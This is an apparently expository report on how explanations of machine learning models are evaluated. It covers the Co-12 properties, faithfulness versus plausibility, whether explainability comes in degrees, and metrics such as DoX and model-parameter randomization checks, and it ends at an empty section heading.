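# Measuring explainability by degree: scoring the properties of an explanation and combining the scores

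## Model explanations and the properties they are judged by

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make the workings of AI models understandable to people. The explanations it produces vary in quality. One may describe a model accurately but run to a thousand items, while another may be short and convincing but wrong. To compare explanations, researchers name the properties they want and try to measure each one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve such properties, each of which an explanation can have to a greater or lesser degree.

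### Why a model's output calls for explanation

A predictive model is a program that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. A neural network can have millions of parameters or more, and a person who read them all would still not know why one applicant got a loan and another did not. For this reason, such a model is often called a "black box".

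Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has given people good reason to trust the system, and they give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They think explanation is needed when a system's builders could not write down everything they wanted from it. For example, a bank may want a fair loan classifier but be unable to state fairness as a formula, or engineers may optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control and leave out how likely patients are to keep to the treatment. An explanation gives people a chance to notice such gaps.

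High accuracy does not remove the need for explanations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back from training. Their explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism. The same classifier was right on 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, not much better than chance.

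### The main forms of explanation

In the definition that Nauta and colleagues adopted, an explanation is a presentation of how a model reasons, works or behaves, in terms people can understand. An explanation method is a procedure that produces explanations. Global explanations describe the model as a whole, and local ones concern a single output. Most of the methods in their survey produce local explanations.

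A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a model that diagnoses flu, sneezing and headache might get positive numbers and the absence of fatigue a negative one. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the numbers shown as colours make a heatmap. Two widely used methods of this kind are SHAP and LIME, the latter introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with some features switched off (words deleted, image patches greyed out), and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and keeps only a handful of features. Their weights are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

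*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f* is the model under study, *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near the input, *π* defines what counts as near, and *Ω* is the complexity of *g*. A longer list of features would usually lower the first term and raise the second, so the method has to trade accuracy against brevity.

A *rationale* picks out a subset of the input as the part that mattered, such as two sentences of a film review or one region of a photograph, without assigning numbers. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, trained to reproduce the original model's outputs so that people can read it instead of the original. The forms overlap, since LIME's weighted sum is also a surrogate, though it approximates the original model only near one input.

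A *counterfactual* states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Explanations in words* are free text that the model itself or a separate language model writes to accompany or follow an output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) excludes sentences that only fill a template with attribution scores, since these restate an explanation of another kind. The review also covers explanations by typical examples and by higher-level concepts, such as a visual pattern that recurs across many images.

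### One loan refusal, explained twice

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) uses the example of Alice, an imaginary applicant whose mortgage application a bank refuses largely because of a classifier's output. The classifier uses her income, credit score, education and age. Here is the refusal in two forms. The attribution scores are invented, and a minus sign marks a push towards refusal.

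| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Credit score −0.50, income −0.30, education −0.05, age +0.10 |
| Counterfactual | With $10,000 more income, Alice would have got the loan |

Alice learns from the attribution that her credit score counted most against her, but not how much it or any other feature would have to change to reverse the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found the same gap in real refusals from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, where SHAP weights did not show which features had to change to get a different decision.

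The counterfactual gives Alice a target but leaves out her credit score. It is also not the only true one, since a new master's degree might have got her the loan too. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes this point with an applicant who might qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which route is easier depends on her circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had already suggested offering several varied counterfactuals for a similar reason. None of them can be relied on if the bank changes its classifier before Alice applies again.

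### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both of Alice's explanations could be accurate, but being accurate is different from being convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model it explains. Plausibility is how reasonable or convincing the explanation seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two, which they thought was dangerous. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

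Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which an explanation is correct but can look wrong to people. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. When it classified a husky in snow as a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow, which correctly shows how this bad classifier works. But the explanation looks wrong to anyone who expects an animal classifier to depend on the animal. Nauta and colleagues observe that it would also score badly on a test that compares the highlighted area with the outline of the dog.

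The heatmaps were also useful. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 10 of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and there was no comparison group. The students answered twice about the same photographs, so part of the change may have come from taking a second look.

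The case was so clear because the experimenters knew what the classifier had learned, having arranged it themselves. Normally nobody knows, so a strange heatmap may mean either that the model relies on the wrong thing or that the explanation method has misdescribed a sound model. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of sound or flawed model with sound or flawed explanation. A person who judges by the look of the heatmap reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

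Plausible explanations can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, because the more plausible heatmaps accompany the right ones, but none of the heatmaps would reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. That leaves indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Their results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

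### The Co-12 properties

Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation, merging terms with nearly the same meaning and giving each property a name beginning with "co". They sorted these properties, called the Co-12, by whether each mainly concerns an explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
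| Content | Correctness (faithfulness) | How accurately the explanation reflects the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity (stability) | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output does not |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well the explanation separates this output from others that might have occurred |
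| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard the features in the explanation, and their interactions, are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | How small the explanation is |
| Presentation | Composition | How clear its format and organisation are |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | How well it fits the user's needs and expertise |
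| User | Coherence (plausibility) | How well it agrees with what people already know and believe |
| User | Controllability | How far the user can correct or interact with it |

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse. A heatmap that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct about that pixel but leave most of the output unexplained. One that marks the entire image leaves nothing out, but it is probably wrong about how much each pixel matters.

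The rest of this report uses the names in brackets for these properties, but other authors use different ones. Faithfulness is also called "descriptive accuracy" and "fidelity", plausibility "persuasiveness", stability "robustness" and "sensitivity", and compactness "parsimony". A word with two meanings causes more trouble than synonyms do. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, while Nauta and colleagues use it for the rate at which a surrogate and the original model give the same output. Nauta and colleagues insist that this is not correctness, because a decision tree can match a network's outputs while following quite different reasoning. Two papers that both report a fidelity score may therefore have measured different things. "Consistency" also has more than one meaning. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable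 Artificial Intelligence Methods*, use it for the similarity of explanations across different models for the same task, which is not what it means in the Co-12.

### Evaluation with and without people

A program can count the features in an explanation, but finding out whether the explanation helps a doctor requires people. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

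*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with their intended users doing real work. For example, doctors use the explanations to make diagnoses, or students use a system that gives homework hints and then take a test. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it is also the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the results with how well human-written explanations help in the same task.

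*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified versions of the real task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of interest, such as a decision tree's depth for how easy the tree is to follow. These tests are inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that kind of model. Tree depth is a sensible measure only if people find shallow trees easier to understand.

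This ranking is mostly compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement, because the two concern different properties. The rule concerns faithfulness, which is a relation between an explanation and a model, so people's approval is no evidence of it. Usefulness and ease of understanding depend on the person who receives the explanation, and no formula can replace testing with people. Several authors whom Nauta and colleagues cite argue that user studies are also biased, because participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expect over those that reflect the model better.

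### What researchers did in practice

Nauta and colleagues also examined how researchers evaluated their explanation methods. They searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words like "explain" or "interpret", and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only hand-picked examples, 58% included some quantitative test, and 22% ran a user study; some did both of the last two. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field of application, so about one paper in twenty tested its method with such experts. Most of the papers with quantitative tests measured one or two of the twelve properties, and those that measured just one often chose plausibility. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over time, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

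A later paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), reports a much lower share. Suh and colleagues gathered 18,254 papers on explainable AI, used keywords to narrow them to 253 that seemed to involve people, and found on reading those that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on human participants. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 22%, because the 18,254 include papers that introduce no explanation method and because the keyword filter was narrow. The filter searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues answer such concerns by saying that even a tenfold error would raise the share to no more than 7%. Their remarks on the 128 studies do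 not depend on the filter. Thirteen of the studies did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

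## Yes or no, or by degree

Asking people to answer yes or no to whether they find a method explainable assumes that a method either has explainability or lacks it. Much of the research on faithfulness made a similar assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that most papers on the subject showed that a method was unfaithful by constructing a case in which it failed. They called this unproductive and asked for a graded standard. Nauta and colleagues later made the broader claim that explainability itself is the degree to which certain properties are satisfied. This conclusion is largely right, but the argument for it has a gap, and "degree" can refer to at least four quantities that need not rise and fall together.

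### How a counter-example disproves faithfulness

Tests of faithfulness are indirect and rely on assumptions about when two pieces of reasoning are alike. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions behind the published tests but did not defend them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be wrong about at least one of them. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter produced such cases by training models to mimic an original model's outputs while yielding different explanations. The *prediction assumption* is that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, so the explanations should be similar too. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues used this assumption when they shifted every input by a constant and checked whether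 the explanation changed even though the output had not. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers can then test a heatmap by deleting the parts it marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

These assumptions are more useful for refuting the claim that a method is faithful than for proving it. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it would require checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them. As a result, even methods that are mostly accurate get many negative results. Some of these results may also be mistaken. The model assumption counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for a network and a decision tree with the same outputs, even though both explanations could be right.

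### From approximation to degrees

The argument for degrees starts from the premise that an explanation approximates a model's reasoning and so, by definition, loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole), the explanation and the reasoning will diverge on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will find such an input, so every method fails a standard that allows no exceptions, and that standard can't help anyone choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the field needs a way to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

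The pigeonhole step shows that explanations lose information, but not that they are false. Suppose a model can arrive at a loan refusal by a million routes, and an explanation method has only a hundred sentences for refusals. Some routes must then share a sentence, but that sentence may be true of all of them, as "your credit score counted most" may be true of every refusal it accompanies. The sentence lacks detail, so in the terms of the Co-12 it is less complete, but it can still be perfectly faithful. Lost information produces a mismatch with the model only when the explanation makes a claim about the part it has lost. LIME's weighted sum makes such a claim, because it implies a particular output for every nearby input.

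The step also fails for an explanation that leaves nothing out, such as a small decision tree printed in full. Jacovi and Goldberg would reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be tested like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a network that weight its inputs, which many researchers thought were self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on this. They can also point to many published cases where explanations of deep networks went wrong. The claim that perfectly faithful explanations of deep networks are rare is well supported, but more by these cases than by the pigeonhole principle.

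Rarity is not yet gradation. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and this doesn't make some machines more perpetual than others. Engineers can still rank machines because they have a different quantity, efficiency, on which the failures differ. The argument for degrees needs a quantity of that sort, and the word "approximation" supplies one, since approximations have errors and errors have sizes. If *f* is the model and *g* a simpler function offered in its place, one such error is

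∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*,

the squared difference between their outputs, added up over all inputs. Two explanations that both fail the strict standard may differ a hundredfold on this measure.

However, it measures the distance between outputs, while faithfulness concerns reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg ask how anyone could compare two reasoning processes, and they leave the formal definition of graded faithfulness as a challenge to other researchers. Their argument for a graded standard is that it would be more useful. This is a good reason to look for a measure of distance between an explanation and a model's reasoning, but it is not evidence that a single correct measure exists.

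They suggest that a method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, for example for judging whether film reviews are favourable but not for answering questions. They also suggest that it might be faithful enough in some region of the input space, such as a neighbourhood of similar inputs or even one input. Both suggestions still permit a yes-or-no answer, but about something smaller than the method as a whole. They also speak of saying "with some degree of confidence" whether a given explanation is faithful, but this is a degree of the observer's confidence, not of the explanation's faithfulness.

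In his master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) reads them as proposing a continuum and tries to detect steps along it. He took a model in which one part answers questions about images and text and another part writes an explanation of each answer. He removed redundant inputs from the explaining part one after another, so that it had to depend more and more on the answering part, and expected faithfulness to rise each time. His score compared the inputs that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. On one dataset, the score rose step by step for the text inputs but not for the images. On a second dataset, it did not do so for either. Either the expected gain in faithfulness was absent in those cases or the score failed to detect it, and without an independent measure it is hard to tell which.

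### How closely, how often, how many

Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use this example to show that a simple explanation can be exactly right within a limited range, since the output equals the input for positive inputs. Suppose one person offers that explanation for all inputs, and another claims that the output is always the absolute value plus 0.1. If the inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the two explanations compare as follows.

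| Explanation | Share of inputs where it is exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Output = input | Half | 5 |
| Output = absolute value + 0.1 | None | 0.1 |

The strict standard rejects both explanations. "Output = input" is right more often, but its rival matches the network much more closely overall. Agreement between outputs is only a stand-in for faithfulness here, but these two measures can disagree in the same way for any property where errors vary in size and are measured over a range of inputs. Calling one explanation "more faithful" than another is therefore not a defined comparison unless the writer specifies which measure is meant.

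Nauta and colleagues add another quantity, the number of properties an explanation satisfies. Because an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa, they wanted a multidimensional result showing the degree to which an explanation has each property. Researchers could use it to check one method or compare several, and perhaps to train models that are both accurate and explainable.

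Explainability could have several parts without varying by degree, though. Twelve yes-or-no answers about an explanation would be "multi-faceted", in their word, but only the number of yeses would vary by degree. The claim that explainability is non-binary therefore has to be defended one property at a time. Compactness is clearly a matter of degree, since an explanation can name three features or thirty. Other properties combine a yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. An explanation either includes information about certainty or doesn't, but if it does, that information can be more or less accurate. A method either always returns the same explanation for the same input or sometimes fails to, and one can count how often it fails. Most of the twelve properties can therefore be graded, but what varies differs from one to the next.

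An explanation could do well on all of this and still leave its reader with questions. For example, a customer may learn that a bank's model rejected her loan application mainly because of the many credit inquiries on her accounts. Even if that explanation is true and concise, she may still want to know which kinds of inquiry count and how to have fewer of them. The number of a person's questions that an explanation answers is therefore a separate quantity, and one research group has tried to compute it.

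### The "degree of explainability" measure

The loan example comes from Sovrano and Vitali's *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), which proposes measuring how well a body of text can answer questions about a subject. They call the result the Degree of Explainability, or DoX. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding.

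The computation starts from a list *A* of aspects to be explained, such as "the risk of heart disease", and a list *Q* of generic questions. Eight of the questions are single words (what, who, how, where, when, which, whose, why), and seventeen are longer, such as "in what case" and "what is the reason". A program splits the text into short clauses, called details. A language model turns each detail and each question into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two such lists gives the pertinence *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ), a number from 0 to 1 for how well detail *d* answers question *q* about aspect *a*. The program drops near-duplicates and ignores pertinences below a threshold *t*. It then adds up the rest:

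*P*(*a*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ), over the details *d* about *a* with *p*(*d*, *q*ₐ) ≥ *t*.

Averaging over aspects gives one score per question,

*R*(*q*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ *P*(*a*, *q*), over all *a* in *A*,

and the list of these scores is the DoX. Since one list cannot be greater than another in any simple sense, Sovrano and Vitali also average *R*(*q*) over all the questions. They call this average "naive", because it gives every question the same weight although people seem to care most about why-questions, but they think any other weighting would be subjective.

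In one example, the subject is heart disease, with aspects such as "heart", "stroke" and "angina". A sentence about being happy that a journal has accepted one's article scores 0. The sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29 on average, with 0.57 for "why" and 0 for "who".

They then scored the on-screen text of two systems with and without their explanations. One was a neural network for loan decisions, explained by CEM, which lists the factors that would have to change for a different decision. The other predicted heart disease and was explained by a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. They scored each system with two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

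| System | Language model | Average DoX without explanations | Average DoX with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | MiniLM | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Loan decisions | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The scores roughly tripled or better in almost every row, but they were almost certain to rise because the aspects included matters that only the explanations covered, such as the relative importance of each factor. Deleting the explanations removed that information. Sovrano and Vitali concede that this is a naive case. As a harder test, they checked whether people do better when the score is higher, using two earlier user studies with more than 190 participants in total, which measured understanding with multiple-choice quizzes. They report P values below .01, so chance is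 an unlikely explanation of the results, but the P values don't show how much better people do for a given rise in the score.

The scores are hard to interpret, and an isolated score of 1.52 carries almost no information. Sovrano and Vitali's shorter paper, *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability* (2022), scored the same two systems with the same Universal Sentence Encoder and threshold as the longer paper, but reported 24.00 and 32.02 for the loan system instead of 0.23 and 0.86. One likely reason is that the longer paper uses a version of the software that removes duplicates more effectively. The explained heart disease system scores well above the explained loan system in the shorter paper (40.12 to 32.02) but slightly below it in the longer one (0.84 to 0.86). Sovrano and Vitali claim only that a higher score means greater explainability for the same subject matter, so they are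 not committed to either ranking.

The formula has no maximum, either. Adding a relevant detail that isn't a duplicate can raise the total and never lowers it, so longer texts have an advantage, contrary to the goal of compactness. The measure also does not test whether the text is correct. If the bank's explanation cited the customer's age when the model had used her credit inquiries, it would probably score about the same. Sovrano and Vitali accept this, holding that truth and explainability are separate and that a false explanation can still be a good one. DoX therefore measures how many questions a text could answer, and a high value is not evidence of faithfulness.

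### Tests that a method passes or fails

Degrees are less natural for axioms, which are conditions that a method should meet for every model and every input. One of these is *implementation invariance*: two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations. A single exception violates it. There is good reason to insist on a yes-or-no answer here, because a person usually has only the explanation of her own case. If the method breaks the axiom once in a thousand inputs, she can't tell whether hers is the exception. A low rate of violations is a good reason to prefer one method to another, but it doesn't guarantee that her explanation meets the axiom.

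An axiom may not be desirable for every kind of explanation. Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical explanations for models that compute the same outputs from the same inputs. Nauta and colleagues list it under consistency, for methods that observe only a model's inputs and outputs, and report Grégoire Montavon's view that it remains desirable for methods that look inside the model. But if two such models work differently inside, a method that explains them identically can't be describing how each one works. The axiom is reasonable for explanations of what a model does, but violating it may be a sign of faithfulness when the explanation is about the model's internal process.

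The *model parameter randomization check*, introduced by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, is a better candidate for a test that an explanation must pass regardless of its other scores. The check replaces a model's trained parameters with random ones, erasing what the model learned, and then produces the explanation again. If the explanation is unchanged, it never depended on what the model had learned. Adebayo and colleagues had noticed that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any classifier. An edge detector would do well by several other standards, because it always returns the same result for the same picture, trivially satisfies implementation invariance, and draws plausible outlines of dogs and wolves. But it fails the randomization check completely, and it makes little sense to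 call its output a slightly faithful explanation of the classifier.

Even so, the check is this decisive only when the two explanations are identical. Two heatmaps rarely match pixel for pixel, so someone has to decide how similar is too similar. Nauta and colleagues recommend repeating the randomization several times, in case two explanations come out alike by chance. They also stress that passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an explanation can change along with the parameters and still misdescribe the model both times.

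A company likewise either complies with a legal duty or does not, but the duty may concern something that varies by degree. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, by Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which called for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" in high-risk systems.

### Explanation and understanding in philosophy

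The most thorough defence of a yes-or-no view comes from philosophy of science, where Erasmus and colleagues argue that making an explanation more complex never makes it less of an explanation. They go through four standard accounts of scientific explanation, each of which has something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. In the oldest account, the process is a deduction from laws of nature and observed facts. For example, one can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by citing a law about magnets and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. Adding the friction of the table and the exact distance of the magnet makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction, so the ball's movement is no less explained.

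They apply this to a network with 18 layers that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network's output for an image can be deduced from a list of every weight in the network and the numbers that encode the image. By their standard this deduction is an explanation, so the network is explainable, although hardly anyone could follow the list. They grant that an explanation can be bad or unsatisfying. They say that complexity reduces understanding, which requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, so the engineer who built the network may understand what a radiologist does not. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is *more understandable*. Their account therefore treats understanding, rather than explainability, as a matter of degree.

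Philosophers define understanding differently, and some definitions allow for degrees more readily than others. As Erasmus and colleagues report, Kareem Khalifa holds that one understands a phenomenon *to the extent* that one grasps the explanations of it, which makes understanding graded by definition. Henk de Regt holds that a phenomenon is understood if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory and meets basic standards such as consistency. But he calls a theory intelligible when a scientist can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and a scientist might recognise many of these or only a few. Either way, the degree depends on who is doing the understanding, so the same explanation can be more understandable to one audience than to another.

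Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observe that what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are. Whether it comes in degrees depends on them too. Sovrano and colleagues compare five philosophical theories, each of which defines explainable information differently. One defines it as information that can fully describe causes, and because of the word "fully", information either meets this definition or doesn't. Another defines it as information that can repair the failures in a person's mental model of something, and a text might repair only some of them.

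### What a cut-off can reconcile

A cut-off turns a graded quantity into a yes-or-no verdict, so the two are compatible. "Sufficiently faithful" already implies a cut-off, an axiom amounts to a cut-off at zero violations, and the randomization check needs one for similarity. Anyone with the scores of ten methods and a cut-off can work out which methods pass, but someone who knows only that all ten failed can't recover their order. This is the soundest part of Jacovi and Goldberg's case, and it doesn't depend on whether perfect faithfulness is possible.

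However, a cut-off can't settle which things belong on the scale. Nauta and colleagues require an explanation to be understandable to people, so the full list of the mammogram network's weights barely qualifies, while for Erasmus and colleagues it fully qualifies. That dispute is partly about the word "explanation", since both sides could agree that the list is accurate and unreadable. They disagree more seriously about false accounts. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to describe the world accurately. On their view, a deduction from the premise that only salt under a magic spell dissolves doesn't explain why salt dissolves, even poorly. If that also holds for AI models, a wholly invented account of a loan refusal isn't an explanation and shouldn't be ranked as one. For Nauta and colleagues, the same account is an explanation with very low correctness, and it could still score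 high on plausibility and compactness.

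## Choosing what to score and which properties count

Anyone designing an evaluation has to decide what the scores will describe, which properties to include, and whether those properties matter for the intended use. Each of these decisions can change which method scores highest. A score can describe one explanation ("it names four features") or a method applied to a particular model and set of inputs ("its explanations are right 95% of the time").

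### The explanation, the method or the model

The choice of property sometimes largely determines what has to be scored. Size can be measured by counting the features in a single explanation, but consistency requires at least two runs on the same input, and stability requires explanations of neighbouring inputs. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) sorted the properties they found in 29 papers along these lines. They assign consistency and stability to the explanation method, and correctness, completeness and size to the explanation. Their scheme has separate places for the model's accuracy and the users' perceptions.

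Metrics also differ in how far they depend on the model and data or interfere with them, which Dembinsky and colleagues call contextuality. They distinguish five levels. A metric may examine only the explanation and the input, observe the model's outputs as well, alter the input, alter the model, or require specially prepared data or models. They hold that only metrics at the first three levels are informative about the explanations people actually receive, and that those at the last two are suited to comparing methods. The randomization check, for instance, alters the model, so its result describes the method and not the explanation of any one loan refusal.

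Researchers also describe models as having stable explanations, as if every explanation method would give the same result. In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that such a claim is invalid unless it is made for a named method or holds across several. They compare a stability claim with no named method to a claim of statistical significance with no named test.

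Elangovan and Ting's evidence comes from three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. Most of each network stayed fixed for the first ten passes through the training data, and more of its layers could change during the next ten. They made heatmaps after the eighth and nineteenth passes and measured their overlap by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in at least one, so a value of 1 means the areas are identical. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes would not affect the result. They repeated the measurement with two heatmap methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++.

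| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. One swap is enough to show that stability doesn't depend on the network alone. It is much weaker support for their advice that developers of medical AI should prefer networks like DenseNet201, since they tested only three networks and two closely related methods.

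"Stability" also has an unusual sense here, because the input stays the same and the model changes. After further training, a network may rely on different parts of an X-ray. A faithful heatmap should then move, so low overlap between the old and new heatmaps is not always a fault.

Elangovan and Ting want papers to report results for at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want benchmarks to publish, for each model *M*, the variance of its scores across a set *A* of methods:

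*σ*²(*M*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ (*S*(*M*, *a*) − *S̄*(*M*))², over all methods *a* in *A*,

where *S*(*M*, *a*) is the model's score under method *a* and *S̄*(*M*) is its average score. For the overlaps above, this gives 0.00002 for DenseNet201, 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.0046 for ResNet50V2. InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 look equally bad, although InceptionV3 has much higher overlaps under both methods. A network that scored terribly under every method would have a variance of zero. The variance is useful only alongside the scores themselves, which is how Elangovan and Ting propose to publish it.

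### Three lists of properties

After deciding what to score, the evaluator needs a list of properties, and the published lists divide these properties differently. Dembinsky and colleagues examined 1,459 articles and kept 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. They reduced the more than 400 metrics in these articles to 41 groups, and classified each group by the properties it measures, the types of explanation it suits and its level of contextuality. They used seven properties of their own instead of the Co-12. An earlier review, *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* by Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), condensed fifteen surveys into eleven criteria. The table shows roughly how the three lists correspond.

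| What the property rewards | Co-12 | Dembinsky and colleagues | Löfström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the model | Correctness | Fidelity | Fidelity |
| Leaving little of the model's behaviour out | Completeness | Fidelity | – |
| Brevity | Compactness | Parsimony | – |
| Features that are easy to understand | Covariate complexity | Parsimony | – |
| Agreement with what people expect | Coherence | Plausibility | – |
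| Different explanations for different cases | Contrastivity | Plausibility | Separability |
| Same explanation for the same input | Consistency | Consistency | Stability |
| Similar explanations for similar inputs | Continuity | Continuity | – |
| Covering many cases | – | Coverage | Representativeness |
| Speed and wide applicability | – | Efficiency | – |
| Users knowing when to rely on the model | – | – | Appropriate trust |
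| Users feeling that they understand | – | – | Explanation satisfaction |

Löfström and colleagues have one more criterion for explanations, whether an input resembles the training data, and four for the model: performance, fairness, privacy and robustness. They include the model because the quality of explanations depends on it. But a bank that added up scores on this list could raise the total by making its classifier more accurate, without improving any explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude accuracy and fairness because they consider these properties of the model.

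They also drop three of the Co-12. They omit composition and controllability because these concern presentation and, in their view, no automatic metric can measure them. They omit confidence because they treat information about certainty as another explanation, to be judged by the same seven properties.

Their decision to merge correctness and completeness is more debatable. They argue that the two are hard to measure separately and that an explanation lacking either misrepresents the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues keep them separate and compare them to precision and recall, two standard measures for search results. Suppose a loan classifier used four of ten available features. An explanation that names two of the four has a precision of 1, because the classifier used both, but a recall of 0.5. One that names all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.4. A single fidelity score might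 not distinguish these failures, and a person deciding whether to ask for more detail would want to know which had occurred.

### The same merit counted twice

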